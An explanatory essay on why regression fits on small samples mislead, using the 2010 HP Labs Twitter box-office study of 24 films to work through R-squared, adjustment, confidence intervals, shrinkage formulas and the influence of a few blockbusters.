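# Small-sample regression in social-media forecasting: why a high correlation across about two dozen cases can mislead

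## The 24-film Twitter study and how to read its numbers

Social-media forecasting uses what people post online to estimate a future outcome, such as a film's takings, a share price or an election result. Much of it relies on regression, a statistical method that fits a formula to past cases so that forecasters can apply it to new ones. A widely reported early example is *Predicting the Future With Social Media* (March 2010), by Sitaram Asur and Bernardo Huberman of HP Labs, Hewlett-Packard's research arm. They related films' opening-weekend revenue to the rate at which people had mentioned the films on Twitter. Their best model accounted for about 97 per cent of the variation in revenue, slightly more than a similar model that used prices from the Hollywood Stock Exchange (HSX), a play-money market in which people trade shares in forthcoming films.

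Asur and Huberman searched Twitter frequently for keywords from film titles for about three months, starting in November 2009. They followed each film from the week before its release to two weeks after it. They included only films that opened on a Friday in wide release and whose tweets they could reliably identify. They excluded the disaster film *2012* because searches for its title also returned tweets about the year. Their final dataset had 2.89 million tweets from 1.2 million users, covering 24 films. They took revenue figures from the website Box Office Mojo.

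The sample size for forecasting revenue is 24, because each film is one case with one outcome to forecast. The tweets enter the analysis only through the tweet-rate, which Asur and Huberman defined as the number of tweets per hour that mention a film. In the week before it opened, *Twilight: New Moon* averaged 1,365.8 tweets per hour, or roughly 229,000 over the week, while *Transylmania* averaged 2.75, or about 460. In the regression, each film has just one tweet-rate and one revenue figure, however many tweets mention it. Ten times as many tweets about the same films would measure each film's rate more precisely, but there would still be only 24 examples of how tweet-rate and revenue are related.

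### Regression, correlation and R-squared

The simplest model in the study has one predictor, meaning a quantity known before the outcome and used to forecast it. In the conference version of the paper, Asur and Huberman wrote it as a straight line:

revenue = β₀ + β₁ × tweet-rate

Here β₀ is the revenue the line gives for a film nobody tweets about, and β₁ is the extra revenue that goes with one extra tweet per hour. A film's residual is its actual revenue minus the revenue the line gives, or how far the film lies above or below the line. The least-squares values of β₀ and β₁ are the ones that make the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible.

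Three of the films show how large a residual can be. *Transylmania* took $263,941 on its opening weekend, *New Moon* took $142 million, and *Avatar*, with 1,212.8 tweets per hour, took $77 million. A line drawn through *Transylmania* and *New Moon* would rise by about $104,000 for each additional tweet per hour and put *Avatar* at about $126 million, which is $49 million too high. The least-squares line, fitted to all 24 films, will differ, but no line that also fits the small films can come close to both *New Moon* and *Avatar*, because the two had similar tweet rates and very different revenues.

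The correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It runs from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). Asur and Huberman found r = 0.90 between a film's average tweet rate in the week before release and its opening-weekend revenue. They also tested tweets that contained web links and tweets that forwarded someone else's post, which they treated as signs of a publicity campaign, and found weaker correlations with revenue of 0.64 and 0.50 respectively.

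R-squared is the share of the outcome's variation that a fitted model accounts for in the cases used to fit it. The Book of Statistical Proofs' *Derivation of R² and adjusted R²* gives it as

R² = 1 − RSS / TSS

where RSS is the sum of the squared residuals and TSS is the sum of the squared differences between each film's revenue and the average revenue of all the films. TSS is therefore the total squared error of someone who knows only the average and guesses it for every film. An R-squared of 0 means that the model does no better than this guess, and an R-squared of 1 means that it reproduces every revenue exactly.

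With a single predictor, R-squared is r multiplied by itself. For the tweet rate that gives 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, so the squared errors around the line add up to 19 per cent of the squared errors around the average. The improvement is smaller when measured in dollars. The square root of 0.19 is about 0.44, so the typical error is still about 44 per cent as large as it would be from guessing the average for every film.

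Adding a predictor to a least-squares model can never lower R-squared, even if the predictor is worthless, because the method can always give it a coefficient of zero and leave the old fit untouched. Adjusted R-squared makes an allowance for this. With n cases and k predictors,

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1) / (n − k − 1)

For 24 films and one predictor, the calculation is 1 − 0.19 × 23/22 = 0.80, which is the figure in the paper. The correction is tiny because there is only one predictor. With eight, the multiplier would be 23/15 instead of 23/22, raising the unexplained share by about half.

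Asur and Huberman reported a p-value of 3.65 × 10⁻⁹ alongside the 0.80 and read it as a sign of "a very strong predictive relationship". The p-value is the probability of a fit at least this close if tweet-rate and revenue had no linear relation and the usual assumptions about the errors held. Under those assumptions, a value this small makes coincidence a poor explanation, but it doesn't measure how many millions of dollars a forecast for the next film will miss by.

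### The models for the first and second weekends

Asur and Huberman then replaced the weekly average with seven predictors, the tweet rates for each of the seven days before release. Adjusted R-squared rose to 0.93. When they added the number of theatres in which the film opened, it rose to 0.973, which the press later reported as "97 per cent". The table shows their results for the opening weekend. Its last column gives the ordinary R-squared, calculated from each adjusted figure with the formula above.

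| Model | Predictors (k) | Adjusted R-squared | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tweet-rate | 1 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Seven daily tweet-rates | 7 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Seven daily tweet-rates and theatre count | 8 | 0.973 | 0.98 |
| HSX prices over time and theatre count | not stated | 0.965 | – |

The theatre count is reasonable to include, since a film can sell tickets only where it is showing, and a wide opening suggests that the studio expects a crowd. On its own, however, it seems to have been a weak predictor of revenue. Techdirt's *Twitter Could Be A Good Predictor Of Box Office Sales* cited Asur for a correlation of only 39 per cent between the two.

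The HSX figure also comes from a regression. Asur and Huberman used the market's pre-release prices and the theatre count as predictors and estimated the coefficients from the same films, rather than testing the price itself as a forecast of the box office. The tweet model's figure was 0.008 higher, but that gap means little without an estimate of how much it would vary from one set of films to another.

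They made three further comparisons. First, they predicted the HSX price after the opening weekend, when the exchange adjusts a film's price to its actual takings. The tweet model reached 0.97 and past HSX prices reached 0.95. Second, they compared their results with an earlier model by Zhang and Skiena, which used news coverage and data from the film database IMDb and had an R-squared of 0.788. Third, they modelled the revenue of all films showing on a given weekend, for four weekends in January and February 2010. Adjusted R-squared was between 0.92 and 0.97. Those regressions had nine predictors (the seven daily rates, the theatre count and the number of weeks since release). Only 16 of the 24 films had opened by the first of the four weekends, and *Transylmania* had already left theatres, so that weekend's regression had at most 15 outcomes if it used the study's own films.

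To predict a film's second-weekend revenue, Asur and Huberman used the sentiment of tweets as well as their number. They had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, label a sample of tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Three people labelled each tweet, and only unanimous labels counted. A language classifier trained on these examples then labelled the rest, and they computed the ratio of positive to negative tweets for each film. Average tweet-rate alone gave an adjusted R-squared of 0.79, and adding the ratio raised it to 0.92. With the seven daily rates instead of the average, adding the ratio raised it from 0.84 to 0.94.

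*The Blind Side*, a sports drama, illustrates what the ratio might be measuring. Its ratio rose from 5.02 to 9.65 after release, and its takings grew from $34 million on the first weekend to $40.1 million on the second, when most films' takings fall. The ratio for *New Moon* fell from 6.29 to 5, and its takings dropped from $142 million to $42 million. Asur and Huberman chose these two films because they fit the idea well, so the examples make the mechanism plausible but add little evidence for it.

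### In-sample fit and overfitting

Every R-squared in the study measures in-sample fit, or how well a model matches the cases used to set its coefficients. Asur and Huberman chose coefficients that brought the model as close as possible to the 24 revenues, then measured how close it had come. This is easy to miss because statisticians call the model's figure for a case its "predicted value" even when that case was used to fit the model. The paper's graph of predicted against actual revenue shows predictions in this sense.

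The danger in judging a model this way is overfitting. Any 24 films have peculiarities, such as a snowstorm on one opening weekend or a burst of tweets after an actor's interview. Least squares fits the coefficients to these peculiarities as well as to lasting regularities, and the part of the fit that comes from peculiarities will not recur in other films.

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, uses a standard decomposition to show where the error in a new case comes from. For squared error, and for a new case with given values of the predictors, it is

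expected error = Var(Y) + Bias² + Var(f̂)

The first term is the scatter that would remain even with the correct formula and perfectly known coefficients, since two films with identical tweet-rates will still earn different amounts. Bias comes from using the wrong formula, such as a straight line where the true relation curves. The last term, estimation variance, arises because the coefficients come from a sample, and a different set of films would have produced different ones. This term deserves attention with 24 films and nine coefficients to estimate (one for each of eight predictors, plus β₀), but in-sample fit and adjusted R-squared both leave it out. If the formula is right, the adjustment gives a fair estimate of the scatter in the first term, but it adds nothing for the uncertainty in the coefficients.

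As a result, a "wrong" model can forecast better than the correct one, as Shmueli demonstrates. A simpler formula has more bias, but its coefficients may be so much steadier that its total error is lower. The average tweet-rate, at 0.80, could therefore forecast new films better than the eight-predictor model, at 0.973. These in-sample figures do not show which would forecast better.

R-squared also depends on how widely the cases are spread. University of Virginia Library's *Is R-squared Useless?* shows this with two artificial data sets of 100 points each, which have the same true line and the same random errors. The predictor runs from 1 to 10 in one set and from 1 to 2 in the other. R-squared is 0.94 for the wide set and 0.15 for the narrow one because the narrow set has less variation to explain. The model is equally accurate in both, with an average squared error of 0.647. The 24 films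 run from 2.75 tweets per hour to 1,365.8, and from a quarter of a million dollars to $142 million. With a spread that wide, a model can reach a high R-squared largely by telling hits from flops, but a studio with a mid-sized film wants a more precise forecast.

### Data available beforehand and forecasts made beforehand

Asur and Huberman stressed that they used "only data available prior to the release" to predict the opening weekend. This is true of the predictors. The tweets came from the preceding week, the HSX prices came from before the opening, and the theatre count was already public. Using only earlier data avoids the serious error of "forecasting" a film's revenue partly from tweets by people who had already bought a ticket.

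Asur and Huberman estimated the coefficients from the films' revenues. The day before the romance *Dear John* opened on 5 February 2010, a forecaster could have looked up its seven daily tweet-rates and its theatre count, but not the paper's coefficients. Those depended on the revenue of *Dear John* itself and of *The Crazies*, a horror film that opened three weeks later. A forecast made before release needs coefficients estimated from other films whose revenues are already known. Asur and Huberman reported no such forecast for *Dear John* or any other film.

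Huberman's account suggests that the team may have done something closer to real forecasting. In an interview for New Tech Post's *Predicting Box Office Returns using Twitter* (2010), he described following films that were about to open and "calibrating to movies that had already opened". If the team did this and recorded its forecasts at the time, they would be far better evidence than an R-squared of 0.973. The paper contains no record of them, and its tables describe regressions on the films together.

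Asur and Huberman noted that they could not use as large a database of films as Zhang and Skiena had, because past tweets were not available and they had only the films they had tracked themselves. This explains why they used 24 films rather than several hundred, but they could still have held some back for testing. Ten of the films opened in 2009 and fourteen in 2010, so they could have fitted the one-predictor model to the first ten and tested it on the rest. The same test would have been close to meaningless for the eight-predictor model, because its nine coefficients could fit ten revenues almost exactly, regardless of the tweets' content.

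The omission was common at the time. Shmueli and Koppius searched 1,072 papers published between 1990 and 2006 in two leading information systems journals. They found 52 empirical papers with predictive claims, only seven of which included proper predictive modelling or testing.

Asur and Huberman still drew large conclusions from the 24 films. They described their predictions as "consistently better than those produced by an information market" and wrote that the method could extend to topics ranging from "the future rating of products to agenda setting and election outcomes". None of the 24 cases was a product rating or an election, so the second claim is a conjecture about fields in which tweets and outcomes may be related quite differently, or hardly at all.

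### How the press received the result

Newspapers and technology sites reported the share of variation explained by the model as a rate of accuracy. The Los Angeles Times' *Twitter* (2010) said the researchers could predict a film's first weekend "with as much as 97.3% accuracy". As examples, it said the method had estimated $30.71 million for *Dear John*, which made $30.46 million, and $16.8 million for *The Crazies*, which made $16.07 million. Both films are on the paper's list of 24, so unless the team calculated these estimates separately before the openings, they show how well the model reproduced revenues already used to fit it.

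An adjusted R-squared of 0.973 means that the variance of the residuals, adjusted for the use of eight predictors, is 2.7 per cent of the variance of revenue, not that forecasts come within 2.7 per cent of the truth. The paper and the newspaper give opening revenues for six of the films, and the spread of those six alone implies a standard deviation of at least $24 million across the whole sample. Multiplying that by the square root of 0.027 gives a typical error of at least about $4 million. An error of that size is trivial for *New Moon*, but it is a quarter of the opening revenue of *The Crazies* and fifteen times that of *Transylmania*.

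Some reporters were more careful. Kuang (2010), in *Twitter Predicts Box-Office Sales Better Than a Prediction Market*, repeated the 97.3 per cent as accuracy and called the result astonishing, but pointed out that the gap to HSX was tiny. Kuang added that Asur and Huberman had not released results for individual films, so it was unclear how much "whales" such as *Avatar* and *New Moon* drove the findings. The statistician Nate Silver told Kuang that there was "some promise here" and expected the method to work better for some audiences than for others, given who used Twitter. Schoen et al. (2013) observed that media coverage presented social media as a reliable and widely accepted source for predictions, when the reality was more complicated.

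Within weeks of the paper, the superhero comedy *Kick-Ass* became an obvious test for the method because it had attracted a great deal of talk online and then disappointed at the box office. In an interview for TheWrap's *Why Tweeting Beats Tracking*, Huberman said the Twitter predictions were 97 per cent accurate. Asked whether *Kick-Ass* exposed their limits, he replied that it would have been great to do that one, but the team had not been tracking the film.

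## How chance and extra predictors raise the fit on 24 cases

The 24 films are a sample of those Asur and Huberman could have tracked. If they had started collecting tweets six months earlier, they would have followed different films and found a different correlation, even if the underlying relation between tweets and revenue had been the same all year. This variation, called sampling error, can move a correlation up or down, whereas extra predictors can only raise R-squared. Standard formulas can estimate both effects. For the Twitter study, they show that the simple correlation is quite uncertain, but they reduce the 97 per cent surprisingly little.

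### A confidence interval for the correlation

A confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the true correlation, meaning the correlation across the whole population of similar films. The method for calculating a 95 per cent interval gives a range that contains the true value in 95 per cent of samples. The online textbook page *Correlation* explains that the calculation needs an extra step because correlations (r) from repeated samples do not follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. For example, if the true correlation is 0.90, a sample correlation can exceed it by at most 0.10 but can fall below it by much more.

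The extra step is Fisher's z transformation, which the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1915:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

On this stretched scale the sampling error is close to normal, and its standard deviation is about 1/√(n − 3) whatever the true correlation. The method is to convert r to z, go 1.96 standard deviations to either side, and convert the two ends back into correlations. For r = 0.90 and n = 24:

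- z = ½ ln(1.90 / 0.10) = 1.472
- standard deviation = 1/√21 = 0.218
- interval for z = 1.472 ± 0.428, or 1.045 to 1.900
- interval for r = 0.78 to 0.96

Squaring the ends of the interval for the correlation gives an R-squared between 0.61 and 0.91. At the bottom of that range, the line's typical error is 63 per cent of the error from guessing the average revenue for every film, and at the top it is 29 per cent. 24 films are therefore too few to tell whether the line is a fairly rough forecasting tool or one that is twice as accurate.

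With 312 films, 13 times as many, the standard deviation of z falls to 0.057. The same correlation of 0.90 would then have an interval from 0.88 to 0.92, and R-squared would lie between 0.77 and 0.84. The interval's width is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many films.

### The sample size at which correlations settle

Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013), in *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?*, considered the same problem for a researcher who recalculates a correlation as each new case arrives. In one of their online surveys, the correlation between two questionnaire scales was 0.69 and highly significant after 20 people, but 0.26 after 274. The responses were in their original order, and the early figure reflected who happened to answer first.

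To find out when such drifting usually stops, they simulated populations of a million cases with known correlations from 0.1 to 0.7. They drew 100,000 samples from each population, tracked the correlation as each sample grew from 20 cases to 1,000, and recorded the point after which it stayed within 0.10 of the true value. For a true correlation of 0.2, which is typical of personality research, 80 per cent of the samples had settled by 238 cases. When the true correlation was 0.7, 80 per cent had settled by 65 cases and 95 per cent by 129. They concluded that in typical research a correlation becomes reasonably stable as the sample approaches 250.

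The finding that stronger correlations settle sooner depends on measuring the allowed range in units of r, so it is not clearly good news for the film study, whose correlation of 0.90 is stronger than any tested. The paper had described a range in Fisher's z, but a misplaced parenthesis made the original program use r instead, as nicebread reported in *corEvol*, the public repository for the paper's code. When the corrected program uses z, the requirement is about 260 cases at every strength of correlation. The correction to the paper defends r as the better choice, which is reasonable for psychologists interested in r itself. For forecasting, r is too lenient at the top of the scale. A range of 0.10 either side of 0.90 runs from 0.80 to 1.00, or from an R-squared of 0.64 to perfect prediction. The same allowance in z runs only from r = 0.88 to r = 0.92, and 24 films are less than a tenth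 of the number needed for that.

### What a tiny p-value rules out

This uncertainty doesn't cast doubt on the existence of a relation, since the whole interval from 0.78 to 0.96 is far above zero and the p-value is 3.65 × 10⁻⁹. But the p-value is a poor guide to forecast accuracy because it depends on the number of cases as well as the closeness of the fit.

With 24 films, a correlation of 0.40 reaches the conventional significance threshold of p = 0.05. Yet the typical error of a line with that correlation is still 91 per cent as large as the error from guessing the average for every film. Schönbrodt and Perugini give a similar example, in which a correlation of 0.40 among 25 people is significant at p = 0.047, but its 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.07, almost no relation, to 0.65, a strong one.

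In a larger sample, a weaker correlation can be just as statistically significant, even though it gives less accurate forecasts. With 312 films, a correlation of 0.33 would have the same p-value as the Twitter study's 0.90. It would account for only 11 per cent of the variation in revenue, and forecasts based on it would be hardly better than predicting the average revenue for every film.

When Asur and Huberman replaced the average tweet-rate with seven daily rates, the fit became closer, but the p-value rose slightly, from 3.65 × 10⁻⁹ to 5.28 × 10⁻⁹. A model with seven predictors is more likely to fit closely by chance, and the p-value takes that into account.

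### How much useless predictors can explain

Suppose someone replaced the tweet-rates and theatre counts with eight columns of random numbers and ran the regression again. R-squared would not be zero. Its average over many such attempts would be

expected R² = k / (n − 1)

With 24 films and eight predictors made of random numbers, the average R² is 8/23, or about 0.35. The denominator is 23 because the 24 differences from the average revenue sum to zero, so any 23 of them determine the last. Each column of random numbers adds, on average, one twenty-third to R², and 23 columns would reproduce all the revenues exactly.

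R-squared also varies considerably around its average. If the errors are normal, eight random predictors will give an R-squared above 0.58 one time in twenty. That value corresponds to a correlation of 0.76 between the model's fitted values and the actual revenues, which many readers would consider strong.

The Twitter model's R-squared of about 0.98 is too far above this range for all eight of its predictors to plausibly be noise. In these 24 films, the predictors added to the average tweet-rate, which are the daily pattern and the theatre count, also matched revenue much more closely than the same number of random predictors would. The average tweet-rate alone gives an R-squared of 0.81, leaving 19 per cent of the variation unexplained. Because that average is the mean of the seven daily rates, the eight-predictor model contains the simple one and adds seven coefficients. Seven useless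 additions would be expected to reduce the unexplained variation to 13 per cent, raising R-squared to 0.87, and one time in twenty they would raise it above 0.92.

Even when a model contains some good predictors, useless ones make its forecasts worse. Mielke, Berry and colleagues (1997) showed this with weather records in *A Single-Sample Estimate of Shrinkage in Meteorological Forecasting*. They treated 3,958 recorded events as a complete population and repeatedly drew samples of between 15 and 500 events. One model used ten predictors, four of which contributed nothing in the full population, and another used only the six informative ones. They compared each fitted model's accuracy on fresh samples with the best accuracy possible using the whole population. The ten-predictor model achieved a smaller share of that best accuracy, and both models achieved more of it as the samples grew.

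### What adjusted R-squared corrects

Adjusted R-squared removes the average contribution of useless predictors. If R-squared is exactly k/(n − 1), the formula gives zero. For the main Twitter model, running the formula backwards recovers the raw figure:

1 − R² = (1 − 0.973) × 15/23 = 0.0176

R-squared was therefore about 0.982. The p-value Asur and Huberman reported, 9.14 × 10⁻¹², supports this calculation. An R-squared of 0.982 with eight predictors and 24 films implies a p-value of about 9.4 × 10⁻¹², and rounding could explain the difference.

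Adjusted R-squared is right only on average. In the one-in-twenty case above, random numbers gave a raw R-squared of 0.58, and the adjusted value is still 0.36.

Adjusted R-squared is also slightly biased. In *Improving on Adjusted R-Squared*, Karch (2020) compared 20 ways of estimating how much variation a regression explains in the population. The samples had 10 to 150 cases and two, five or ten predictors, with 100,000 data sets generated for each combination. With ten cases and five predictors, adjusted R-squared was too low by as much as 0.05 on average. With 150 cases, the bias had practically disappeared. A more complicated formula, published by Olkin and Pratt in 1958, has no bias under the usual assumptions. For the Twitter model it gives 0.975 instead of 0.973, so the choice of formula makes no practical difference here.

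A larger limitation is that all these formulas estimate the accuracy of the best possible equation, and calculating that equation's coefficients would require data on every film in the population. The formulas don't subtract the accuracy lost to errors in coefficients estimated from 24 films.

### The Stein formula for new cases

Psychologists have worked on this deduction for decades, because they often use regression to predict how applicants will perform in a job or a course. They call the loss of accuracy on new cases shrinkage. Walker (2007), in *Estimation Methods for Cross-Validation Prediction Accuracy*, gives a formula usually credited to Charles Stein and Richard Darlington:

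expected predictive R² = 1 − (n − 1)/(n − k − 1) × (n − 2)/(n − k − 2) × (n + 1)/n × (1 − R²)

The first fraction is the ordinary adjustment. The second allows for errors in the coefficients of the predictors, and the third for error in the overall level of the forecasts. For the Twitter model:

1 − 23/15 × 22/14 × 25/24 × 0.0176 = 0.956

The table applies the formula to all three tweet models for the opening weekend.

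| Model | Predictors (k) | R-squared | Adjusted R-squared | Expected predictive R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tweet-rate | 1 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Seven daily tweet-rates | 7 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Seven daily tweet-rates and theatre count | 8 | 0.982 | 0.973 | 0.956 |

This result weakens the case for dismissing the study because it used eight predictors on 24 films. The formula lowers the largest model's fit the most in proportion to its unexplained variation, but that model still comes out well ahead. A simpler model can sometimes forecast better, but the formula's results show no sign of that here.

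The loss is more noticeable in dollars. When R-squared falls from the raw 0.982 to the predictive 0.956, the unexplained share of the variance grows by a factor of 2.5, which raises the typical error by nearly 60 per cent. If the standard deviation of revenue is $24 million, the low estimate used earlier, the typical error rises from about $3.2 million on the films in the sample to about $5 million on new ones. An error of $5 million is almost a third of what *The Crazies* took on its opening weekend.

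The three fractions together multiply 1 − R² by 2.5. The expected R-squared stays high here because only 0.0176 of the variance was unexplained. With the same eight predictors and 24 films, an R-squared of 0.80 would fall to an expected 0.50, and one of 0.60 would fall to zero, no better than guessing the average. Many social-media studies report fits in that middle range, where the number of predictors matters a great deal.

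Walker's textbook examples show the same contrast. In a set of 13 measurements of the heat given off by setting cement, four predictors give an R-squared of 0.982, the same as the Twitter model's, and the formula reduces it only to 0.954. In a set of 20 anger scores with two predictors, the formula reduces R-squared from 0.255 to 0.016, even though this set has more cases per predictor.

### How well the formulas perform in simulations

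Drasgow, Dorans and Tucker (1979), in *Estimators of the Squared Cross-Validity Coefficient*, could not find the formula in the paper by Stein that others had cited, and traced it to a 1969 work by Herzberg. They simulated populations in which the best equation explained between 0 and 45 per cent of the variation, and drew samples of 30 to 240 cases with four, eight or twelve predictors. The formula's estimates were too low, especially for weak relations and small samples. An alternative by Michael Browne was nearly unbiased.

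Part of this disagreement comes from different definitions of success. Drasgow and colleagues wanted to estimate the squared correlation between forecasts and outcomes. Some errors that matter in practice don't affect that measure, since forecasts that are all $20 million too high can still correlate perfectly with revenue. Such errors do lower predictive R-squared. In one of their simulated populations, the best equation explained 45 per cent of the variation. Equations with twelve predictors fitted to 30 cases produced forecasts whose squared correlation with the outcomes averaged 0.246. Under the same conditions, the expected predictive R-squared is close to zero. The forecasts put cases in roughly the right order, but they varied so much that guessing the average would have produced errors of about the same size.

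The choice of formula hardly matters for a relation as strong as the Twitter model's. Browne's formula, which starts from the adjusted R² of 0.973, gives 0.960, and Stein's gives 0.956. Drasgow and colleagues noted that the bias shrinks as the correlation rises. They also noted that an earlier simulation by Schmitt, Coyle and Rauschenberger had found the Stein formula accurate for multiple correlations (correlations between the outcome and the fitted values) from 0.634 to 0.965. The Twitter model's adjusted multiple correlation is 0.986, just above that range.

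Further simulations support using Browne's formula when the relation is weaker. *Estimating R2 Shrinkage in Multiple Regression* tested formulas of both types on 500 artificial samples for each set of conditions. Browne's formula gave the most stable estimates of accuracy on new cases, while Pratt's did best at estimating the population R-squared. Karch notes that the journal article with the same title, by Yin and Fan (2001), judged the formulas by bias alone.

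The seven daily tweet-rates in the film data probably overlap a great deal, because a film that draws heavy discussion on Monday usually draws it on Tuesday too. Overlap makes the separate coefficients hard to interpret, but in the same simulations it had no dramatic effect on how well the formulas worked, which depended most on the number of cases per predictor.

### Ten cases per predictor

A popular rule of thumb is to have at least ten cases per predictor. The Twitter model had only three films per predictor, so it was far too large by this standard. Its eight predictors would have needed 80 films, and 24 films would have justified only two predictors.

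The rule comes mainly from medical statistics, where the outcome is often an event such as a death and the ten refers to events rather than patients. Even there, some later simulations found that five to nine events per predictor could be enough, and van Smeden and colleagues (2016) found no rationale for the ten-event criterion in logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no outcomes.

In ordinary regression with eight predictors, the Stein formula implies that errors in the estimated coefficients increase the squared forecast error by about 64 per cent when there are 24 cases, and by 13 per cent when there are 80. The rule of ten cases per predictor therefore keeps the increase modest, but whether that is acceptable depends on how strong the relation is. If the best possible equation has an R-squared of 0.973, going from 24 films to 80 raises the expected predictive R-squared only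 from 0.956 to 0.970. If the best equation has an R-squared of 0.10, as one for daily share prices might, 80 cases satisfy the rule but give an expected predictive R-squared of −0.02, slightly worse than guessing the average.

Newer guidance replaces the fixed ratio with targets for the finished model. For medical models of events, Riley and colleagues (2018) proposed three:

- Estimation should exaggerate the effects of the predictors by no more than about 10 per cent.
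- The raw and adjusted R-squared should differ by no more than 0.05.
- The sample should give a precise estimate of the overall risk.

The first two apply easily to film revenue, and the Twitter model meets both. Its adjusted R-squared is 99 per cent of the raw figure and only 0.009 below it.

The likely size of the errors in a revenue forecast is harder to estimate, because fitting nine coefficients to 24 films leaves only 15 independent pieces of information. The 95 per cent interval for the size of the typical residual runs from 26 per cent below the estimate to 55 per cent above it. The earlier figure of $4 million could therefore be anything from $2.9 million to $6.1 million, even before allowing for errors in the coefficients, so a studio would have little idea how wide a margin of error to put on its forecast.

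### The assumptions behind the 0.956

The expected predictive R-squared of 0.956 assumes, among other things, that the researchers fixed the predictors in advance. The formula uses k = 8, which is correct if Asur and Huberman chose these eight before looking at the revenues, but too low if they tried others and kept the ones that fitted best. Mielke and colleagues chose their predictors from the full population instead of from each sample, and they warned that their results do not apply to studies that use the same sample to choose predictors and estimate coefficients. Choosing predictors from the sample does not always make the formula much less accurate. In *Estimation of the Squared Cross-Validity Coefficient*, Kennedy simulated a search for the best subset of predictors and found the Stein formula at least as good as cross-validation. That result holds for the populations Kennedy considered,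 and the formula still can't account for predictors that a researcher tried and never reported.

New films must also resemble the old ones. The formula assumes the next film is drawn from the same population, which here means wide releases that opened on a Friday in the winter of 2009–10 and had titles that were easy to search for. Asur and Huberman cited a figure of 23 million unique Twitter users in January 2010. If that number had doubled by the following winter and people had tweeted about films at the same rate, every film's tweet-rate would have doubled too. The old coefficients would then have doubled the part of each film's predicted revenue that was based on tweets, even though no more people were going to the cinema. Even a carefully adjusted R-squared from the first winter would not reflect this error.

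The remaining conditions are that the errors be independent, roughly normal and similar in size from film to film. Independence is doubtful because the 24 films opened on only 12 weekends. Four of them opened on 8 January 2010, so a snowstorm that weekend would have affected all four, and they were also competing for the same audience. Errors of similar size are even less likely, because *New Moon* took more than 500 times as much as *Transylmania*. A forecast for *New Moon* could be wrong by $5 million, but no sensible forecast for *Transylmania*, which took $264,000, could have been too high by that much.

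## How a few very large films can decide the result

Cinema revenue is heavy-tailed, meaning most films take modest sums and a few take enormous ones. On the weekend of 20 November 2009, *New Moon* took 55 per cent of the combined revenue of 127 films (The Numbers, *Weekend Domestic Chart for November 20, 2009*, 2009). *Early Prediction of Movie Box Office Success Based on Wikipedia Activity Big Data* (Mestyán, Yasseri and Kertész, 2013) cites evidence that film income follows a Pareto law, under which very large values are far more common than under a bell curve.

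R-squared increases the imbalance because it is based on squared differences. A film that earns $120 million more than the average counts 144 times as much as one that earns $10 million more.

### Each film's share of the variation

The table lists each film in the Twitter study with its opening-weekend revenue and its share of the total squared deviation from the mean (TSS in the formula for R-squared). The last column shows the same share calculated from the logarithm of revenue.

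| Film | Opening ($ million) | Share of TSS, dollars (%) | Share of TSS, logarithms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New Moon* | 142.8 | 62.7 | 15.8 |
| *Avatar* | 77.0 | 12.6 | 8.9 |
| *Sherlock Holmes* | 62.3 | 6.6 | 7.0 |
| *The Blind Side* | 34.1 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| *The Book of Eli* | 32.8 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| *Dear John* | 30.5 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| *The Princess and the Frog* | 24.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| *Legion* | 17.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
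| *Edge of Darkness* | 17.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| *The Crazies* | 16.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| *Daybreakers* | 15.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| *Tooth Fairy* | 14.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| *When in Rome* | 12.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| *The Spy Next Door* | 9.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| *Leap Year* | 9.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| *Invictus* | 8.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| *From Paris with Love* | 8.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| *Youth in Revolt* | 6.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| *Did You Hear About the Morgans?* | 6.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
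| *Armored* | 6.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| *Extraordinary Measures* | 6.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| *Pirate Radio* | 2.9 | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| *The Imaginarium of Doctor Parnassus* | 1.8 | 2.1 | 9.7 |
| *Transylmania* | 0.3 | 2.4 | 38.3 |

The figures come from The Numbers' charts for the weekends of 13 and 20 November; 4, 11, 18 and 25 December; 8, 15, 22 and 29 January; and 5 and 26 February. *The Princess and the Frog* and *The Imaginarium of Doctor Parnassus* opened in only a few theatres, so the table, like the study, uses the weekend when each expanded.

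*New Moon* alone accounts for 63 per cent of the variation in revenue. Together with *Avatar* and *Sherlock Holmes*, it accounts for 82 per cent, leaving 18 per cent for the other 21 films. The mean opening is $23.4 million, but the median is $13.2 million, and 17 of the 24 films opened below the mean.

The standard deviation across the full list is $31.4 million, well above the minimum of $24 million inferred earlier from six films. An adjusted R-squared of 0.973 therefore corresponds to a typical residual of about $5.2 million. The Stein formula's 0.956 corresponds to a typical error of $6.6 million on new films, which is half the median film's opening.

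### What "97 per cent of the variation" measures here

Suppose a forecaster knew the exact openings of the three biggest films but only the average for the other 21, $13.4 million, and predicted that average for each of them. The forecaster's R-squared would be 0.91.

The main Twitter model did better than that. Its squared residuals total about 1.8 per cent of TSS. Even if all of that error came from the 21 smaller films, the model would still account for about 79 per cent of the variation among them, so the three hits can't have produced the whole in-sample fit.

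There is no such assurance for the average tweet-rate alone, because it leaves 19 per cent of the variation unexplained, and the variation among the 21 smaller films is only 8.6 per cent of the total. Asur and Huberman published average tweet-rates for three films, *New Moon*, *Avatar* and *Transylmania*. If each of the other 21 had received exactly 100 tweets per hour, their tweet-rates would have carried no information about which of them would earn more. The correlation across all 24 films would still have been 0.87, compared with the 0.90 in the paper.

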